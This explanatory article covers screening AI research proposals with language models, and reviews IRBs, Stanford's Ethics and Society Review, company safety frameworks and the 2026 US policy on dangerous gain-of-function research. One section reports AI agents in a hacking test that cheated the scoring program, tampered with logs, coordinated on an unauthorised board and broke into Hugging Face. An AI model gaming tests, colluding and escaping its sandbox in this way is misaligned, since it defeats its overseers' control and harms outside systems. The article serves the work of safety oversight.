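# Using language models to screen AI research proposals for dual-use and safety risks

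## What does it mean to screen an AI research proposal with a language model?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to process and produce ordinary prose. Screening an AI research proposal with one means giving it the proposal and a written list of concerns before the work begins, then using its answers to choose which proposals a person should read more closely. The main advantage of screening this early is that a team can still change its design, add a test or restrict who receives the results, and nobody has yet built anything that could leak or misfire.

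A research proposal is a written plan for work, submitted to a funder, an institution or a company for approval. "AI research" includes both research on AI, such as training a new model, and research that uses AI as a tool in another field. The AI section of the European Commission's guide for applicants, *EU Grants* (2021), applies equally to projects that develop AI systems and projects that only use them, because the way people use a system can change its ethical character.

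The author of the plan may be a person, a person with AI help, or an AI system. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports on a study of 5,700 confidential submissions and 131,000 awards, which found that use of language models in US federal grant proposals has risen steeply since 2023. The AI Scientist, a system summarised in *Hephaestus* (2026), goes from idea to drafted paper and simulated review, mostly within machine learning. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), a project on AI-drafted plans for machine-learning research, names dual use as a risk of such systems and calls for human oversight and safety checks specific to each field. Who or what wrote the plan makes little difference to a screen, because the hazard lies in what people or machines would do if they followed it.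 Style is a poor guide to content, since language models may pull proposals toward the typical phrasing of their discipline, as *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) argues, and an unfamiliar plan can then sound familiar.

### Misuse and accident

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. Because the term can cover a great deal of science, US biosecurity policy has a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern", for life-science work that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety on a broad scale. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) extends that category to AI models that work with biological data.

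A safety risk is the risk that the research or the resulting system will cause harm even if no one intends it. Examples include a laboratory accident or an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) acting outside the limits its developers set. A proposal can carry both dual-use and safety risks, and a screen that covers only misuse will miss the safety risks.

### An example: a model for vaccine design

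Suppose a university team wants to take a protein-design model, an AI system that proposes new proteins with chosen properties, and fine-tune it (train it further) on viral surface proteins. These proteins sit on the outside of a virus, where the immune system can recognise them, so they are natural targets for vaccines. The team hopes to help vaccine developers and plans to release the finished model openly, so that anyone can download and run it.

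Nothing in this plan suggests bad intent, and the benefit could be large. But learning what the immune system recognises also reveals what it fails to recognise. Pannu and colleagues listed AI capabilities that correspond to the older categories of dual-use biology. In 2025 they judged that scientists had fully realised and validated only one of their examples, the generation of viral variants that evade immunity. The vaccine team's work is close to that example.

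A careful reviewer would put questions of this kind to the team:

- What could the finished model do that tools already open to the public cannot?
- Would the abilities that serve vaccine design also serve someone who wanted a virus to spread more easily or escape immunity?
- Who will test for those abilities before release, and what result would stop the release or change it?
- Why does the release have to be open? Would access for registered vaccine researchers do most of the same good?
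- Does the team intend to make any of the proteins in a laboratory, and if so, which committee oversees that work?

Much of this follows the approach of Pannu and colleagues, who want evaluators to ask about capabilities instead of checking for names on a list of pathogens, to prioritize pandemic-scale harms, and to do so before developers deploy a model. Lists draw a clear line, but they go out of date and can give a false sense of security. Asking these questions need not lead to a refusal, because the team may have good answers, and where it does not, a safer version of the model or narrower access may be enough.

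### Screening, review and approval

Screening is a quick first check to identify which proposals need closer review. In a review, people with relevant expertise read the plan in depth, question the applicants and judge the risks. Approval is permission for the work to go ahead, perhaps on conditions, from someone with the authority to give it.

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research funding programme, shows how the stages connect. Applicants first answer yes-or-no questions in ten categories of ethics issue, including AI and potential misuse of results, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026). If they answer yes, they must describe how they will deal with the issue. Two ethics experts then screen the shortlisted proposals, examining the full content of each as well as the applicants' own account, according to the European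 Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022). The experts can clear a proposal, clear it on conditions, or send it to a full ethics assessment if the issues are serious or complex. A proposal that still lacks clearance after a second assessment cannot receive funding.

The European experts can clear a proposal themselves, a power that a language-model screen should not have. A clean result from a model means only that the model did not flag the proposal. But if nobody else in the process is looking for hazards, a proposal with a clean result goes straight on to funding. The screen has then in effect approved the proposal, even though nobody decided to give it that power.

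### The steps of a screen

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) give a detailed example of a screen they built for biology preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Most of the steps also apply to proposals, although preprints describe finished rather than planned work.

**Intake.** Someone has to decide which text to give the screening model (the language model that does the first check). Sharma and colleagues used only titles and abstracts, and they acknowledge that the revealing details are usually in the methods, supplements and code. A similar gap could be serious when screening an AI proposal. The abstract for the vaccine project, for example, might describe the medical goal but not the open release, which might appear only in a data-management annex.

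A **keyword filter** is an optional step that takes little compute. It searches for listed terms and drops every text that contains none of them. The preprint screen searched for terms from US and international control lists, including the names of dangerous organisms, and kept 2,361 of 52,713 papers. This kind of filter misses hazards described in other words. It also suits AI research less well than biology, because the vaccine team could write "viral surface proteins" throughout without ever naming a listed virus.

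**Scoring against a rubric.** A rubric is the written list of criteria and score levels that the screening model applies. Sharma and colleagues used 17 criteria, each scored from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (explicit and unambiguous evidence). They instructed the model to consider both direct evidence, which the text states outright, and contextual evidence, which the design of the experiment implies. A score of 3 required clear contextual evidence or partial direct evidence. The table below shows what a much shorter rubric for AI proposals could look like, with scores of 1, 2 and 4 for cases in between.

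| Criterion | Score 0 | Score 3 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful capability: could the result help someone cause large-scale harm? | No plausible route to such harm | The data or methods imply such a capability | The plan gives such a capability as an aim or expected result |
| Loss of control: could the system act outside its limits? | It takes no actions of its own | It acts through tools in a closed test setting | It acts on live systems or laboratory equipment, with no stated way to stop it |
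| Release: who will be able to use the result? | The team alone, under access controls | Outside users after a check | Anyone, with no means of recall |
| Safeguards: what testing comes before release? | Specific tests, and a result that would halt release | Tests, with no stated consequence | None |

Suppose the vaccine team promises a misuse test but does not explain what would happen after a bad result. A reasonable scorer might give the plan 3 for capability, 0 for loss of control, 5 for release and 3 for safeguards. The average is 2.75, which looks unremarkable because the zero for an irrelevant criterion lowers it. A screen should therefore compare each criterion's score with the threshold separately.

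A language model's scores for the same text can vary from run to run, and the order of the questions can affect them. Sharma and colleagues ran every assessment three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and averaged the scores for each criterion. Agreement between runs is evidence only of consistency, because a model that misunderstands a method may well misunderstand it in all three runs.

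**Threshold.** The threshold is the score at which a proposal goes to a person. In the preprint screen, it was a mean of 3 on any one criterion. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 just reach it, and scores of 2, 3 and 3 just fall short, though few readers would see much difference between the two papers. With the sample rubric, the "any one criterion" rule would flag every harmless model that a team planned to release openly. It would make more sense to let the first two criteria trigger a flag and use the other two to decide which flagged proposals a person reads first. The threshold is a policy choice, since a lower one catches more hazards but sends more harmless work to reviewers.

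A person who reviews a flagged proposal needs the model's reasons as well as its score. Sharma and colleagues required a line or two of evidence with each score. *SciTrace* (2026) describes a safety module that checks the experiment plans of AI research agents and outputs a risk level, the categories of risk, a justification and a recommended action. The reviewer can compare the reasons with the proposal, then dismiss a weak flag in minutes, question the applicants or start a full review. But the justification is also generated text, so the reviewer should check it as carefully as the score.

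A screen needs to keep records because someone may later need to know why a proposal was approved. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) presents BLAZE, an AI research system in which people approve the topic, the idea and the experiment before the work moves on. For each decision, the system stores who made it, when, the reasons, its scope, the version of the work it covers and a digital fingerprint of the file. Recording the version matters because teams revise their proposals, and a clean result for one draft is no evidence about a later one. A screen would also need to store the version of the model and the rubric, and the score from every run.

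### Hits, misses and false alarms

Every screened proposal ends up in one of four groups.

| | The screen flags it | The screen lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly hazardous proposal** | Hit | Miss |
| **Harmless proposal** | False alarm | Correct pass |

Sensitivity is the share of hazardous proposals that the screen flags, so a screen that flags eight out of ten has a sensitivity of 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless proposals that it lets through. Neither figure means much alone, because a screen that flagged everything would have perfect sensitivity and one that flagged nothing would have perfect specificity. A proper test therefore needs both hazardous and harmless proposals. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the safety check in Google's hypothesis-generating system on 1,200 research goals designed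 to be hazardous and about 2,000 safe ones.

The base rate is the share of all proposals that are hazardous, whether or not the screen flags them. When it is very low, even a good screen can flag more safe proposals than hazardous ones.

A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time and perhaps delays a project, but a person can correct it. A missed hazard moves to the next stage looking like a correct pass, so an organisation that reads only its flagged proposals will never learn how many it has missed. Someone, usually a panel of experts, also has to decide what "truly hazardous" means, and the experts may disagree. Sharma and colleagues had no large set of expert judgements to compare with, so we cannot work out the sensitivity of their screen from their scores.

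### Who might run a screen

Applicants could screen their own proposals first, while the plan is still easy to change. Sharma and colleagues suggest that funders ask for a brief dual-use self-assessment with applications for high-consequence research, and a language model could help draft it. The applicant knows the project best and has the most to gain from a screen that finds no risks.

Universities and other research institutions are better placed to act on a flag because they already have committees. The same paper proposes that biosafety committees, which oversee work with dangerous biological material, use light screening tools to decide which submissions their experts should read first. But an AI project with no laboratory work may never reach such a committee.

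Funders see many proposals at once and control the money. Some are already experimenting with AI in selection, though not to look for hazards. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain that sorted applications by merit. UK Research and Innovation, the main British funder, has opened data on up to 2,000 proposals to researchers who want to test whether generative AI could reduce the work of peer review. Applications to the agency have risen by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants has halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. A funder with that workload has a reason to add a hazard check to the same software, but a model that can identify weak proposals may not be able to identify dangerous ones.

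Publishers and preprint servers come last in the sequence. They can still limit how far the details spread, but by then the team has done the work and, in the vaccine example, may have released the model months earlier.

An AI company can screen research that no funder or committee sees. Co-Scientist, described by Gottweis and colleagues, runs an automated safety review on each research goal a scientist enters and then on the hypotheses it generates. Companies also monitor their general-purpose chatbots. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. It blocked them, though no law required it to, as Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report*. A company monitoring a chatbot often sees only a series of requests, not the full plan, and it cannot see the work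 of a team that runs an openly released model on its own computers.

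## Who reviews AI research for harm before it starts?

In universities, the main check on research before it starts is the institutional review board (IRB), called a research ethics committee in many countries, which must approve research on human participants. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) reports that most AI research never goes before an IRB because US boards do not treat a study of an algorithm as a study of people. Some funders and conferences have added their own reviews, and AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to examine.

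### What an IRB checks

US boards work under a federal regulation called the Common Rule, Part 46 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It grew out of abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. The rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). Each board must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other connection to the institution. Members may not review any project in which they have a conflicting interest. A board may invite specialists to advise it, but they cannot vote.

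Before approving a study, the board must find that the design keeps risks to participants as low as reasonably possible. It must also find those risks reasonable in relation to any benefit to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. It checks that the researchers choose participants fairly, ask for informed consent and protect private data.

One experienced board member can approve a low-risk study alone, but only the full board can reject one. This protects applicants from hasty refusals. A hazard screen needs the opposite arrangement, because the worst mistake there is approving a dangerous proposal too quickly.

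### When AI research counts as research on people

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation, including development and testing, designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Plenty of AI work fits that definition, but most of it doesn't involve human subjects as the rule defines them. A human subject is a living individual about whom the researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. The table below applies these definitions to some typical projects.

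| Project | Research on human subjects? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model on published mathematics problems | No | The researchers collect nothing about any person |
| Surveying adults about a chatbot | Yes, but often exempt | One exemption covers surveys that record answers without identifying anyone |
| Training a diagnostic model on named patients' records | Yes, unless an exemption applies | The records are identifiable private information |
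| Training a model on public forum posts | Usually not | The authors could not expect the posts to stay private |
| Posting AI-written arguments to see whether readers change their minds | Yes | The researchers interact with the readers and study their responses |
| Fine-tuning the vaccine team's protein model | No | The data describe viral proteins |

A project can also escape review because of who funds it. When the US Department of Health and Human Services revised its rules in 1981, it considered requiring IRB review for all research on people at the institutions it funded, regardless of who paid for the research. It dropped the idea after many objections and after its lawyers found no clear basis for it in statute, but it still urged institutions to review studies it didn't fund (Federal Register, 1981). A company that experiments on its users with its own money may therefore have no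 federal duty to seek IRB review.

### Why boards leave out long-range effects

If a project does reach a board, the Common Rule instructs the board not to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among the risks it weighs. The section containing the approval criteria was still part of the regulation in June 2026, according to the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2026), the government's continuously updated online edition.

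The exclusion came from a national commission whose recommendations shaped the 1981 rules. A few commenters on the draft found the clause unclear and wanted it deleted, while a few others agreed that boards should not consider such effects. The Federal Register also shows that many commenters doubted boards had the expertise to judge even a study's scientific methods. A board that struggles to judge the methods is poorly placed to predict how others will use the results years later.

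The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the health department, later gave a fuller defence in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). It argued that long-range effects are speculative and often depend on a chain of other events. The committee did want boards to consider direct harm to people outside a study, such as a relative who catches an infection from a participant. It illustrated the limit with a hypothetical study of aggression in the brothers of young offenders. A board should consider whether the study might stigmatise the families, but not whether the results might lead the authorities to put such families under surveillance. The committee was aware of complaints about "mission creep", in which boards take on one duty after another and neglect their main one.

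This is a reasonable way to limit the work of a small committee, but it excludes most of what matters in dual-use research. SACHRP treats a harm as remote when it depends on a chain of events, even if the harm is foreseeable, and misuse always depends on a later decision by someone else. A board could therefore see clearly how someone might misuse a result and still have no authority to consider that risk.

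As planned, the vaccine project involves no human subjects, so it needs no IRB approval. Suppose the team adds blood samples from named volunteers to learn which viral proteins their antibodies recognise. If the work has federal support, an IRB would check the consent form, the risks of drawing blood and the protection of the volunteers' data. It could count the importance of vaccine knowledge in the project's favour, but it could not count against the project the chance that someone would use the open model to design a virus that escapes immunity.

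University officials can still stop the project after the board has approved it, but someone has to tell them about the danger. Some groups have tried using language models to help with a board's work, but a model that applied only the board's criteria would miss the danger too.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Ethics committees can also struggle with AI research that falls within their scope. In April 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly used language models to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the people on the forum had not given informed consent.

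The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the post. In the second, it also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another language model had guessed from their posting history. In the third, the replies came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had changed someone's mind. A researcher checked the generated comments for harmful content.

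A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the wider project in 2024. A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025) that the project's stated subject was whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion, and that the chatbot experiment was one of its four studies. The university told 404 Media that the committee had warned the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding.

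After the outcry, the university stood by its approval but warned the principal investigator. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. According to Live Science, the researchers decided not to publish their results, and the committee planned to review studies more strictly, including by coordinating with online communities before an experiment begins.

The long-range-effects rule had nothing to do with this failure, since Swiss researchers do not work under the Common Rule and the main complaint concerned consent, which is central to any ethics committee's work. A US board might have cleared the study too, because the Common Rule allows boards to waive consent for some minimal-risk research, and the Zurich committee rated the risks as minimal. But under the long-range-effects rule, a US board would have had to disregard the wider danger that others might copy a successful method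 to manipulate voters.

The researchers told the model in its instructions that the Reddit users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy, The Decoder reported. The users had not given consent. A reviewer who had only a summary about reducing polarisation could not have known about the false claim. In an AI experiment the prompts are part of the method, much as the dose is part of a drug trial, so researchers should submit them for screening along with the proposal.

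### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to examine the effects on society that institutional review boards (IRBs) leave out. Participating funders enforce the review by withholding a grant until the researchers have completed it.

Along with their proposal, applicants submit a short statement that describes the most serious risks to society, to groups within it and to other societies, and explains how the project's design will reduce them. The funder first judges the scientific merit of the applications and forwards only those it wants to support. A panel of faculty members from different fields then comments on the risks, usually over one or two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The researchers answer in writing and may commit to further safeguards. The panel can recommend against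 a project, but Bernstein and colleagues describe rejection as rare.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It followed up with the researchers at least once on all the large grants and on 29% of the smaller seed grants. In a later survey, 58% of the researchers felt that the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. The 95% confidence interval for the 58% is 37% to 77%, which implies only about 26 responses. The survey is decent evidence that researchers tolerate the process and weaker evidence that it changed their projects. It did not test whether the process prevented any harm.

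By November 2024 the scheme had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funding. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI, 2024) reported that bias came up as a risk in 80% of the projects it funded and deliberate misuse in 61%. The Stanford panel interpreted misuse broadly. In one project, it worried that insurers might use a cancer-diagnosis tool to deny claims. A screen that rejected every project whose results somebody could misuse would flag most AI projects, so a screen for large-scale harm would need a much stricter definition.

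One case closely resembles the vaccine example. A team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, a project that an IRB would probably never have seen. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that someone could use the same tool to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and to monitor how people used it, but the panel judged these safeguards too weak for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The researchers then consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel, which began developing its own framework on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

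Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is still in use. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals with an August deadline, required a one-page ESR statement and listed the panel's recommendation among the selection criteria. The institute expected to award about 25 grants of up to $75,000. Projects that don't need this funding can go ahead without the review.

### Conference review

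Academic conferences review far more AI research, but at a later stage. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began asking authors for a statement on the broader impact of their work in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist in 2021. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a short justification. The questions cover possible harm to society, safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse, and IRB approval where it is needed. An honest "no" is not in itself a reason for rejection. Reviewers can refer a worrying paper to colleagues who specialise in ethics.

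Bernstein and colleagues consider conference requirements such as ethics checklists worthwhile, but object that conferences enforce them only at the end of the research, after the team has chosen its data, models and methods and run its experiments. The most a conference can then do is refuse the paper. A checklist may still have some influence earlier, because researchers who know the questions in advance can plan for them, but a team that does not intend to publish at the conference has no reason to.

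### What AI companies assess

Much of the most advanced AI research takes place in companies. The leading ones publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they look for in their most capable models and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both mainly cover models. Staff test a model for abilities such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, compare the results with thresholds, and choose safeguards to match. OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards during development for models at its highest risk level, so the assessment can begin well before release.

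A company can use tests on one model to anticipate risks in the next, but those tests cannot show whether a particular experiment is designed safely. Neither framework creates a committee that must approve each research plan before work begins.

Companies can choose to review research for harm before it starts. According to Bernstein and colleagues, Microsoft has had a Research Ethics Review Program since 2013, and it considers effects on communities and societies as well as on individual participants. They describe this breadth as rare. Decisions about publication are better known because outsiders can see the result. In 2019 OpenAI first released only a smaller version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and published the full model nine months later. OpenAI had already trained the full model when it decided to delay the release.

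State law adds duties for the largest developers but does not require anyone to review their research plans in advance. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The framework must address catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its own models, so it covers some internal research, but the company assesses those risks itself.

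New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so it does not cover university laboratories. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework, but if the framework doesn't cover the approval of experiments, the audit may not either.

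### A hazard that arose during the research

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and outside investigators published their findings on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The agents were supposed to work separately, each in its own sandbox, a closed software environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Within four hours they had developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym, the test they were taking. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, they then worked together for several days to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs. About 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack.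 Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that most of this activity seemed aimed at finding out how the test was scored. Their investigation was independent but brief, with a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

A proposal for this test would not have mentioned Hugging Face, because nobody planned to attack it. It could, however, have revealed several warning signs: a large number of agents, a task that consisted of breaking into software, and a score that they could raise by cheating. It would presumably also have described the sandboxes. On the sample rubric in the previous section, an agent that "acts through tools in a closed test setting" scores 3 for loss of control. That is just enough for a flag. But any serious test of hacking skills would get the same score, so the flag would be useful only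 if a reviewer followed it up with specific questions:

- Can an agent in one sandbox leave a message that an agent in another can read?
- Does any route lead from the sandboxes to the internet, and who has tried to find one?
- Can the agents reach the scoring program or the logs?
- Who is watching during the run, and what would make them stop it?
- Could the team begin with ten agents and inspect their behaviour before starting a thousand?

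The first three questions are about the computers, and the proposal can only assert the answers. Neither a screening model nor a human reader can tell from the phrase "isolated sandboxes" whether the sandboxes are isolated, so somebody has to test them. Even a thorough test might not have predicted the message board or the attack, so the plan also needed monitoring and a clear rule for stopping. A reviewer can insist on both in advance without guessing exactly what will go wrong.

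California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

### More plans than people can read

Asking such questions about every experiment takes time, and the number of experiments may soon grow very quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it does not measure the number of separate plans. Still, a model that leads a project also has to plan it, and models write plans much faster than people can read them.

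Stanford's panel reviewed about 160 proposals over about five years, or roughly 32 a year, and each review could take a week or two. A company with hundreds of agents designing experiments could produce as many plans in a day as the panel reviewed in a year. To check them all before they ran, the company would have to leave most of the first reading to software.

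## How is risky biology research screened, and does the screening reach AI work?

Biologists who want US federal money must check their own plans for dangerous results before they apply. A university that receives federal life-science funding must check computational biology projects against the same rules, but the rules rarely stop such a project unless it leads to work with a real organism. They do not apply to AI research outside biology.

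The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20 and released on July 28, bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which makes a biological agent such as a virus more dangerous, and for some research abroad. A separate check comes later, when a laboratory orders synthetic DNA.

### From a list of pathogens to a test of risk

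The policy replaces earlier ones from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the older system as built around a limited list of regulated pathogens, so a researcher could make an unlisted microbe dangerous without triggering a review. The new policy covers any biological agent and bases review on what the research could do to it.

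The older system also depended heavily on referrals. From 2017 an expert panel at the health department was supposed to vet the riskiest experiments, but Reason (2025) reported that it reviewed only a handful and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. Funding agencies decided which experiments qualified, so the panel couldn't catch hazards in experiments the agencies didn't send to it. The 2024 policy left that decision with the agencies.

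In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days, but it took more than 14 months. He also told agencies to pause suspect projects in the meantime.

Under the new definition, DGOF research is work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules
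- weakening a helpful immune response or the effect of a vaccine
- helping the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or better at spreading
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that has died out or been eradicated

The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include heavy losses in farm trade and a surge in hospital admissions that the health system can't handle. An information hazard, meaning knowledge that is itself dangerous, can count towards these consequences.

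The policy classes a project as "potential DGOF research" if experts in the field would expect it to lead to one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. An agency may fund potential DGOF research after an outside review, but a project that poses a "substantial risk" is forbidden. The policy gives no number for either threshold.

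### One proposal, step by step

Suppose the vaccine team has finished its protein-design model and wants to test some of the designs in a laboratory by building altered surface proteins into a live virus and measuring whether antibodies from vaccinated people still block it. The results could help vaccine makers prepare for new variants. But a virus that those antibodies failed to block would be very close to the second outcome on the list. The team applies to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

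Before applying, the principal investigator, who leads the project, must decide whether the work is DGOF or potential DGOF research and sign a statement called an attestation. Under the policy, investigators are to consider informational and technological risks as well as biological ones.

If the project might qualify, the investigator must also prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis with the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with enough life-science expertise to judge such work and no conflict of interest. The policy encourages universities to add local residents and members of their biosafety committee. Because the investigator first decides whether a project might qualify, the review entity may never see a project whose own team thinks it poses no danger.

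A designated university official also certifies that the application is accurate and truthful, and the university attests that someone has evaluated the proposal and that the investigator has classified it correctly. At a large university, the official could have to certify hundreds of proposals a year, most of them harmless, and may have little choice but to trust the investigators.

NIH must then review the attestation for every life-science proposal it is considering for funding and look for hazards the applicants failed to declare. This is the first reading by anyone outside the university. A screening model would probably be most useful here, because the agency has to find a few risky plans among many safe ones. The policy neither requires nor forbids using one.

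If NIH still wants to fund the project, the team and its committee write a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place, whereas mitigation plans in many fields explain how to do dangerous work safely. The vaccine team might, for example, replace the live virus with a particle that carries the altered protein but cannot reproduce.

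The plan goes to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. It should answer within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in an emergency or a case critical to national security. Its members are officials and outside experts in fields that include microbiology, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The policy does not name AI among these fields, although the body can add others. The body makes a recommendation, but the funder, here NIH, makes the final decision, as under the older policies.

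After the award, the university's committee must evaluate the project at least once a year. If the work turns out to meet the DGOF definition, or may meet it, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the university and NIH within 24 hours. OpenAI's hacking test needed a similar rule for stopping and reporting.

### Audits and penalties

A project skips the outside review body if its investigator attests that it is harmless and no one objects. To catch mistakes, the review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of these attestations each year.

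Random audits can help estimate how many hazards a screen misses. Suppose researchers file 1,000 negative attestations in a year and eight of them are wrong. If the auditors recognised every error, an audit of 250 would find two on average, and the body could then estimate that there were about eight in all. But with so few errors, the audit would have about a 10% chance of finding none. The policy also sets 25% as the maximum, so the body could audit far fewer attestations or none.

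Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. One researcher's violation may count as a violation by the whole university. The penalties can apply to researchers who fail to recognise and report unexpected DGOF research, as well as to those who lie. Future grants must also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the federal government.

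Such heavy penalties should discourage careless attestations, but they also give nervous researchers a reason to declare almost anything as potential DGOF research, which would send many harmless projects into a long review.

### Which deadlines has the government met?

| Task | Deadline, counted from July 20 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the third-party review body | October 18, 2026 | No public announcement |
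| Draw up lists of foreign "entities of concern" | November 17, 2026 | No public list |
| Issue agency guidance | November 17, 2026 | No public guidance from NIH |
| Set up institutional review entities | January 16, 2027 | Not yet due |

The government appears to have missed its October and November deadlines, although it may have done some of the work without announcing it, because the policy requires officials to publish the lists only "as appropriate". The policy also gives agencies 180 days for their guidance in one passage and 120 in another. NIH adopted the 120-day period in its July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

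The same notice keeps suspect projects on hold until both the guidance and the review system exist, so the delay directly holds up research. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports 40 projects paused since 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

Universities have until mid-January to set up their committees, but the policy is inconsistent about which of them need one. CITI Program, a provider of research-ethics training, points out that one passage requires a committee only where research has DGOF potential, while another requires one at every institution with federal life-science funding. An institute that does all its biology on computers could reasonably read the policy as requiring a committee or as not requiring one.

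### Too strict or too loose?

ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy turns several complex and subjective policies into one clear standard and will help restore public trust. NIH Director Jay Bhattacharya argued in the Wall Street Journal that some research is too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders should all be accountable for how they assess it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*.

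Many scientists doubt that the standard is clear. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, *Science*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought its purpose was "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. The American Society for Microbiology warned that its broad categories could weaken the response to future outbreaks. The society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

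Some people who work in infection control are also unconvinced. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Brenna Doran, a consultant, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. The record of the 2017 panel is a fair answer to her first question, but the second remains open.

The tuberculosis projects partly support the critics. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it's an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. But agencies paused those projects under the 2025 order, before the new definition existed, and the review body might allow many of them to resume.

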